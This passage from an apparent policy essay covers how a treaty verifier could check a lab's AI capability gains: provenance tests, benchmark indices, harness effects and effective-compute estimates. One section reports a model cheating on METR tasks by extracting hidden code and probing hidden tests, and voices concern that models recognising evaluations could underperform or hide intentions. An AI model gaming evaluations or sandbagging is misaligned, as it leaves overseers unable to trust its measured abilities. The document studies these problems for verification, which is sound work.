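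The exact p-values are valid only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has deliberately disguised the copy. A second test avoids these assumptions by comparing how the models' units respond to inputs. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results behaved as p-values should on 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for every related pair. It also identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

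This is probably the best test for a verifier to use to check whether one model descends from another, since declared labs might have to hand over their weights anyway. It needs the weights of both models, which may belong to rival companies. But its output is a single number, so a trusted cluster could compare the weights without either company seeing the other's.

In the hypothetical example, the inspector could compare the new checkpoint with every stronger model that the verifier has on file. A clear match would show that the lab's declaration was false. It would also make it less likely that the lab had invented a new training method, although the inspector would then have to ask how the stronger model got its ability.

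### Distillation, and tests that use only a model's output

If the test finds no match, the lab may still have used a stronger model as a teacher. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights, and the unit-by-unit comparison isn't designed to detect distillation.

Output-based tests can in principle detect more, and they don't require the suspect model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so the order is unique to one run. The test takes passages from the source model's training data and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. If it predicts the later passages better, it probably descends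 from that run, because an unrelated model's predictions should not correlate with the run's random order.

Researchers tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. The verifier would need the source model's training data in its original order, so an agreement would have to require labs to keep it.

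Another version of the test can be applied to text alone. An inspector could use it to look for distillation by checking whether a particular model wrote some of a lab's training data. It can work with a few hundred tokens, but it requires several extra copies of the source model, each made by repeating the last part of its training, such as the final 1%, with the data in a different order. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest run the draft agreement allows, repeating the final 1% would take 10²² FLOP per copy, which is the level at which the agreement's monitoring begins. A version that avoids the retraining needs several hundred thousand tokens.

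Comparing two models' answers alone can mislead an inspector about whether one model was derived from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models that learned from similar data sometimes behaved more like each other than a real descendant behaved like its parent. AI companies train on much of the same public text, so an inspector who relied on resemblance could wrongly accuse a lab of copying.

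More careful comparisons of answers do fairly well. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports over 90% precision and 80% recall for a test that only requires sending questions to the models. Recall of 80% means the test finds 80 of every 100 related pairs, and precision of 90% means 10 of every 100 pairs it flags are unrelated. That is useful for deciding where to look, but one wrong accusation in ten is far too many for a treaty. The share of wrong accusations would probably be higher in practice if related pairs were rarer among the inspected models than in the experiment.

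*Stemma* (2026) needs more access to the source model, including the scores it assigns to each possible next token, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect model. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to defeat the test. That assumption may be reasonable when a company suspects a customer of breaking its licence, but a verifier can't make it about a lab that has a treaty violation to hide.

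Server records may be better evidence of distillation than anything in the finished model, because a student model needs a very large number of answers from its teacher. If the same lab owns both models, the requests for those answers should appear in its logs. If another company owns the teacher, that company has records of who requested what, and the lab under inspection can't edit them. The inspector still has to work out how many of the 8 points come from distillation, since a lab could distil an old model and develop a new algorithm in the same month.

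Finding no sign of descent is much weaker evidence than finding one. Further training can remove the traces, and the six exceptions among the fine-tuned models show that a test can fail to give a strong result even when nobody is trying to defeat it. The inspector also needs a candidate parent to compare against, so the test can't identify a parent that nobody has declared. Random sampling also misses undeclared models. The 48% chance in the example applies only to the 200 checkpoints on the list, so a 201st that the lab left off would never be drawn.

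## Measuring capability well enough to compare two models

Suppose the inspector has both checkpoints from the invented case, the original model and the retrained one, and is satisfied that both are genuine. According to the lab's records, the new model scores 8 points higher on a capability index. Checking that figure takes two measurements, and an error in either can create a false gain or hide a real one.

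### From many benchmarks to one score

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some within months, so two models from different years have often never been tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, according to the *Overview* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings. A chess site can rate puzzles as well as players, which lets it compare two players who have never met and have solved different puzzles. In the same way, the index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and one formula connects them:

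P = σ(α(C − D))

P is the model's expected score on the benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with subscripts to show which model and benchmark each number belongs to. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

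A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has taken 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put them on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

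Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model improves by 8 points, from 141.4 to 149.4, the formula predicts that its score will rise from 42% to 58% on WeirdML and from 30% to 70% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement is therefore much easier to see on ARC-AGI.

When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete. At that rate, 8 points would correspond to about a threefold increase.

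Each score comes with a 90% interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interval for each of the lab's models extends 3 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference extends about 4.2 points either way (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 4 to 12 points. The inspector should take both scores from the same run of the calculation, since new data can shift a model's score even when its own results haven't changed. The same applies to private variants of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* mentions one of these, the AECI, which Anthropic uses for its own models.

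A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field. This matters if an agreement is mainly about models that can do AI research, because a lab could build a model that is excellent at research but unremarkable on the index. An inspector would want the separate benchmark results as well as the overall score.

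### Scores near the ceiling

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are nearly useless for comparing strong models. This example sets α to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, which makes one unit of capability much larger than an ECI point. A model whose capability matches the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. On a benchmark three units easier, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 98%.

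With 100 questions, the random error in the difference between the two scores is typically about 7 percentage points on the well-matched benchmark and 2.5 on the easy one. A gain of 23 points on the well-matched benchmark is therefore more than three times the typical error, while a gain of 3 points on the easy one is barely larger than the typical error and could easily be luck.

Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. That requirement gets harder to meet as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its successor could be far better at mathematics and cybersecurity, but its score could rise by at most two percentage points on the first benchmark and not at all on the second.

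Even a perfect model can't score 100% on a benchmark with faulty questions, such as a coding test that rejects a correct fix or a mathematics problem whose official answer is wrong. Ho and colleagues say that some benchmarks have high error rates, citing earlier analyses of SWE-bench Verified and of OSWorld, which tests computer use.

The effect on a comparison can be larger than the error rate suggests. Suppose 10% of the questions on the easy benchmark are impossible to get right. The two models would score about 86% and 88% instead of 95% and 98%. Anyone who put those scores into the formula without correcting for the faults would find a gain of about a quarter of a unit, when the real gain was one unit. (A model that scored 95% on that benchmark would be suspicious in a different way, since it must have passed some questions that no correct answer could pass.)

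Some errors raise scores instead. A lab can train its model towards the benchmarks in the index, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. Developers may also report only their better results. Epoch AI limits that problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish scores whether good or bad.

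### The software around the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and context during a task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, the choice of harness changed scores more than most new models do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to summarise long conversations so that they fit in memory. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

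| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model and the same announcement. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in the second harness than it did at maximum effort in the first. If ARC-AGI-3 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the step from 62.7% to 98.6%, both at maximum effort, would correspond to roughly 18 ECI points, more than twice the gain the inspector is trying to check. The real slope may be quite different, and one benchmark out of 41 has a limited effect on the total, but a lab could change the harness for many of its benchmarks at once.

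Two months earlier, OpenAI had run a similar experiment on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score rose to 38.3%. A comparison that tested an old model with the first setup and a new model with the second could therefore report that the score had nearly tripled, even if the two models were identical.

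Astra's score of 99.9% circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW also made in its launch coverage. TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

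OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize says a generic harness allows fairer comparisons between companies, and now publishes results from both setups. For a verifier, a common harness is better for comparing the lab's old and new models, while the lab's own harness gives a better idea of what its agents can do at work. Running each model in each harness would take four sets of tests and show how much of the 8 points came from the harness. If most of them did, the verifier would still want to know whether the new harness came from restricted research.

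### Cheating and a shortage of hard tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model over a hundred software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

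GPT-5.6 Sol made that calculation almost meaningless. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
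|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

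The time horizon had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. Neither figure is obviously right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is.

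METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was reasonable for METR's purpose, but a verifier would be testing whether the lab had departed from the trend, so it couldn't use the trend to choose between the measurements. It would have to fix the loopholes and run both models again. Both runs would need the same instructions, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

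Even when a model is honest, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it in order to find the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

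Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's figures as they stood in October 2026, gives the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The later model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long, but its interval in the same collection runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours and overlaps with the earlier one. The overlap doesn't mean the two might be equally good, because both models took many of the same tasks, so some of the error is common to both and cancels out in the comparison. Lee thinks the newer model is clearly better, but that it is unclear by how much. A verifier needs to know the size of the gain to judge whether extra computation explains it.

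When few tasks are still hard enough for the newest models, choices made during the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) corrected one error in its statistical model in March, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A larger revision in January replaced the testing software and some of the tasks. METR (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. Most new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, but together the revisions made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster.

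METR could repeat the measurement for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed substantial changes to the harness. An agreement could avoid the first problem by requiring labs to keep old checkpoints runnable, so that inspectors can run newer tests on them.

Harder tasks are expensive to make because people have to attempt each one to establish how long it takes, and a task that takes a person a month is hard to time even once. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from the models' own results, using the same kind of formula as the ECI, and then converts it into human time. This is cheaper, but it gives little information about a task that no model has solved.

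METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The same problem occurs outside METR's tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra also came close to the top of that test, and the resulting estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

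### Why a low score proves less than a high one

If a model solves hundreds of sound tasks that it has never seen, it has the ability to solve them, because luck could explain only a few successes. A poor result has many more possible explanations. The harness may have discarded the model's reasoning, the tester may have chosen the wrong settings, or the model may have needed a little extra training to use an ability it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol did score 13.3% in one harness, but that score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

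Elicitation means removing such obstacles, and more of it usually raises the score. A lab may have spent months finding the best way to run its own model, while an outside tester has a week. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. Astra built its own map-readers, search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

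The asymmetry matters little when checking whether a model exceeds a capability limit, because one convincing score above the limit is enough to show that it does. It matters more when comparing two models. The gain is the new model's score minus the old model's, so a low score for the old model overstates it. If the lab tested the old model carelessly and the new one with great care, some of the 8 points will come from better testing. Even if the new model's result is sound, the size of the gain is uncertain unless the old model was tested with the same effort.

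A model may also recognise that it is being tested. After OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before answering), METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in the model. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform below its ability.

Reading a model's chain of thought helps only while it accurately reflects the model's intentions. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also says it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

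### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on the podcast ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, an agreement that depends on comparing frontier models would be hard to make work.

Other critics doubt that the tests measure the right thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that automatically scored tasks leave out the messiness of real work. He also says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks there than METR's chart implies.

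These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work, but they matter less for comparing two models. A bathroom scale that reads 5 kilos too heavy can still show that someone has gained 8. The comparison fails if the error changes between models, which could happen here. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer. A lab could therefore make large gains on automatically scored tests and much smaller ones elsewhere. Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. An inspector could include such tasks, but they need human judges, who are slow and may disagree.

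The verifier can partly answer the more general objection by writing private tests, but somebody then has to keep writing harder ones as models improve. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, because outsiders can't audit the tests as they can a public benchmark. A lab accused on the basis of a private test would have to trust the verifier's own checks or ask for a neutral expert to see the questions.

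A fixed harness removes one source of false gains, but it can still favour a model trained to work with that kind of harness, and it will become outdated. If the verifier updates the harness, it has to rerun the tests on the old models.

Averaging nine independent runs cuts random error to a third of what a single run has. It doesn't correct mistakes that every run shares, such as a bad harness, a faulty answer key or a model that recognises the test each time. Repetition can also be expensive. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, so nine such runs would cost roughly $235,000 for one benchmark and one model.

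Scher expects verifiers to fine-tune a model on similar tasks before testing it, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Fine-tuning also makes the result depend less on the model's willingness to cooperate. But enough training will teach a model something new, so the score also reflects how quickly it learns, not just what it could already do. Using the same training data and the same amount of computation for both models makes the comparison fairer. Even if the old model still scores badly, different training might have closed much of the gap.

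## How much improvement the permitted inputs would explain

Even if careful testing confirms the 8-point gain in the invented case, the gain is suspicious only if it is larger than the lab's declared inputs would normally produce. The lab declared twice the computation of the original run and no new methods, so the inspector has to work out how many points doubling the computation normally adds, and then whether anything innocent could explain the rest.

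### Effective compute

Researchers compare gains from computation with gains from better methods on a single scale, called effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, defines this as the physical computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms or data. A method that halves the computation needed for a given score therefore doubles a run's effective compute.

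With F for the physical computation and A for algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is

E = F × A

and the expected score rises with its logarithm:

expected score = a + m log₁₀ E

Every tenfold rise in E adds m points, whether it comes from more chips or better methods. The constant a cancels when the inspector compares two models. The unexplained gain is whatever the declared inputs don't account for:

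unexplained gain = observed gain − m log₁₀(E_new / E_old)

E_new includes only inputs that the lab declared and the agreement permits. In the invented case, the lab declared no new methods, so A is the same for both models and the ratio is 2.

### What a doubling is worth

The inspector still needs a value for m. One way to get it is to divide a year's progress at the frontier by a year's growth in effective compute. In a hypothetical year, frontier models gain 15 index points, training computation grows fivefold, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. The fivefold figure matches what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models.

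Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and m is 15/log₁₀ 15, or about 12.8 points per tenfold rise. Doubling the computation explains 12.8 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3.8 of the 8 points. If better methods supplied the other 4.2 points, they would have to be about 2.1 times as efficient as the lab's old ones (10^(4.2/12.8) ≈ 2.1).

If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, m falls to about 10.2. The doubling then explains 3.1 points, and the remaining 4.9 correspond to methods about three times as efficient. Faster progress in methods makes this lab look worse because the 15 points a year are fixed. If more of them come from better methods, fewer come from extra computation, which is all the lab declared.

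Ho and colleagues measured the effect of computation more directly. They fitted a line to each of three families of Llama models. Models within a family were trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of computation. Converted to index points, the average slope is roughly 9 to 11 per tenfold rise in computation, and the families range from about 7 to about 12. The average is close to 10.2 but doesn't independently support that figure, because Ho and colleagues used the same slope for their sixfold estimate of efficiency growth. The slope also comes from only twelve models.

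A verifier could get a better prediction by asking a declared lab to make its own before a large run. The lab would train several small models with the declared methods and data, each with a different amount of computation, fit a line to their scores, and send the verifier the score it predicts for the large run. The prediction would still be an extrapolation, but it would be based on the lab's own methods rather than on old Llama models, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the result.

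All of this assumes the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute. Existing data fit a straight line reasonably well, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship may not be linear. If returns to compute diminish near the frontier, a doubling explains less than 3 or 4 points there, and more of the gain remains unexplained.

Errors in the two inputs that seem most reliable can matter just as much. In the earlier example, measurement error meant the 8-point gain could be between about 4 and 12 points. Subtracting 3.1 to 3.8 points leaves between almost nothing and almost 9 points. That range is much wider than the one produced by choosing between threefold and sixfold efficiency growth.

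The declared doubling could also be false. If the lab used four times the computation, that would explain 6.1 to 7.7 of the 8 points without any new method. The lab would then have misreported its chips rather than its research. The declaration should also cover post-training, which many public estimates of training computation leave out. Otherwise, a lab could truthfully report doubling its pre-training computation without mentioning a tenfold increase in post-training computation.

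### Why estimates of efficiency growth disagree

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of that range exists because the estimates measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from an earlier paper that Ho also led, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the earlier paper studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of slightly less than threefold a year. This estimate covers pre-training only.

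The newer sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues includes some of the effect of post-training, because it uses benchmark scores. It ranges from about 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because the three Llama families imply such different slopes. Other reasonable choices in the same paper give central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold.

The highest estimates come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less computation than any before it. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

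Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because once one model has a capability, other developers know it is possible and can train on that model's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore relevant to a lab that was behind its competitors when it retrained its model, but it overstates how much a lab already at the frontier would ordinarily improve.

The data are also thin. At one capability level, Scher's method gives a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter objected that the results depended on two models that used a lot of computation, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method too sensitive to individual models. Ho and colleagues give a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed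 about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. Naively extrapolating from that difference gives an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3-fold to 4-fold a year describe different things. Two concern training efficiency, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

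Epoch AI's essay settles on about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author admits that the number might change from day to day. This is what the range does to the invented case, still assuming 15 points and fivefold growth in computation a year:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Points per tenfold rise in effective compute | Explained by doubling computation | Left over | Methods that would account for the rest |
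|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 times as efficient |
| 3-fold | 12.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 times |
| 6-fold | 10.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 times |
| 10-fold | 8.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 times |
| 20-fold | 7.5 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 times |
| 50-fold | 6.3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 9.5 times |

The last column is nearly useless as evidence because it runs from a minor improvement to a major one, but the estimates are much closer when converted into time. Methods 2.1 times as efficient represent about eight months of ordinary progress if efficiency grows threefold a year, and methods 9.5 times as efficient represent about seven months if it grows fiftyfold. An inspector could therefore say that the new model's methods look seven or eight months ahead of what the lab declared, without settling how fast efficiency grows.

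Even that statement compares the lab with an industry average, and labs differ widely in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed to reach a given capability differed up to 61-fold between developers, while efficiency improvements shared across the industry came to only 7.5-fold over the period studied. An inefficient lab could therefore make its methods three times as efficient without using anything its competitors would consider new.

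### Methods that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important methods improve efficiency by different amounts at different run sizes. The formula doesn't account for this, because it uses one efficiency number for runs of every size.

They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained small models of both designs, with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and measured how much computation each design needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of typical notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

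Most of the other improvements tested, such as different activation functions and ways of normalising the numbers inside the network, each saved less than half the computation. Their combined benefit was about the same at every size tested.

Another method whose benefit depends on scale is the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computation into a larger model. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that the model and its data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at small scales, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of computation.

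The transformer, the Chinchilla rule and other methods can account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The first two provide 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The other methods contributed only about 2.6-fold, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts to roughly 9% a year.

Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from training larger models with a few old ideas. In that case the inspector should attribute more of the yearly 15 points to computation. The top row of the table shows the extreme case, in which new methods contribute nothing and the doubling explains 6.5 of the 8 points. That is probably too generous to the lab, because the Llama models were already transformers and their measured slopes suggest that a doubling is worth 2 to 4 points.

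The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. An inspector should compare a lab's new methods with the ones it used last time, because a comparison with something older could make ordinary scaling look like a discovery.

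A verifier who trains small models to save compute could also find no difference between the old and new code, even if the new code contains a forbidden method that brings large gains only in a full-sized run. Training at several sizes would help, because a performance gap between the two that widens with size is a warning sign even if it is small at first.

The evidence for these effects is limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000. In an essay, Epoch AI makes the same criticism of an earlier version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues add that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

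### Innocent sources of the remaining gain

The 4 or 5 points left over in the main example could still have a harmless explanation. Distillation, covered earlier, is one possibility.

**Better data.** The lab said it was retraining the model to update its knowledge, so the data must have changed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much data can matter. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 dataset was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 one, while the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 one.

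On those figures, data improved about 1.5-fold a year. A twofold or threefold gain would take roughly two to three years at that rate, so better data could explain the whole remainder if the original dataset was old or badly filtered. Millidge makes the broader argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from worse data.

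To check this explanation, the verifier needs hashes of both datasets and a description of how the lab filtered them. It could then train four small models, one for each combination of old or new code and old or new data. If the score rises mainly when the data change, a new training algorithm is less likely.

Whether the improvement was permitted is a separate matter. Scher expects data improvements to be hard to define in an agreement and suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models allowed to produce it, or the subjects it covers.

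**Longer reasoning.** A model can also score higher because it reasons for longer before answering. A commenter on Scher's post points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without it. This 9-point gap is on a different index, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8 points, but it shows how much this setting can matter.

The lab should declare the reasoning settings behind each score and the average number of tokens the model used. The inspector can then run both models under the same token limit, and repeat the comparison at several limits. If the gap in scores disappears, the gain came from using more computation on each answer.

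Training a model to reason is different from letting it reason for longer. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training computation. If that effect held across the whole index, it would add 10 to 13 points in the main example, more than the entire gain. The lab's post-training records would be needed to determine whether the old model had this kind of training.

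A new harness could explain some of the improvement, so the lab should declare which harness produced each result and keep a working copy of the old one for the four sets of tests described in the previous section. This is probably the easiest explanation to check, because it requires no new training.

A lab may only now have adopted a method that others published years ago. If its original run followed Kaplan's rule, switching to the Chinchilla rule could bring a gain of up to 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of computation, enough to explain the remaining improvement. Millidge noted in 2025 that the training algorithm Muon was only then beginning to replace the standard AdamW.

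A declaration of "no new methods" is too ambiguous, because "new" could mean new to the lab or new to the world. The lab should list every change between the two runs and cite the first publication of each method, with its date. The inspector could then ask for small repeat runs that each leave out one change.

The gains from separate improvements won't simply multiply. Multiplying the gains Gundlach and colleagues found for individual changes would predict a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave 7.9-fold. In Patel and Han's experiment, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint rate they report comes to about 15-fold over the six years. A lab that lists five modest improvements and multiplies their published benefits will probably attribute too much of the jump to them.

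Two runs with the same code can produce models of different quality by luck, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Patel and Han repeated each run in their scaling comparison at least three times with different random numbers. Even so, the recipe for the model GPT-NeoX did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at their largest size, after doing better at several smaller ones. They suspect that noise in the benchmark scores caused this reversal.

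How much luck could explain depends on how much results vary between repeat runs. If runs typically differ from their average by 1 point, the difference between two models typically varies by about 1.4 points, and a remainder of 4 or 5 points is hard to put down to chance. If runs typically differ by 3 points, the difference varies by about 4.2, and chance could easily explain the same remainder. Both spreads are invented. Measuring the real one would mean repeating a frontier run several times, which would be extremely expensive. Researchers can afford to repeat small runs, but the spread may be different at full size.

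The inspector should also ask how many full runs the lab started. If the lab trained five models and submitted the best, it would get some improvement from selection alone, and it would have left the other four runs out when it declared that it used twice the computation.

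## Finding the cause of a capability jump: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic spent much of 2026 trying to work out why its models were improving faster than before. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its research, which no rule forbade. Like the inspector in the invented case, Anthropic, and later METR, started with a model that scored higher than expected and had to find the cause. This is the best-documented case of an inference similar to the inspector's. No inspector has yet had to decide whether an unexpected gain broke an AI agreement, because no such agreement is in force.

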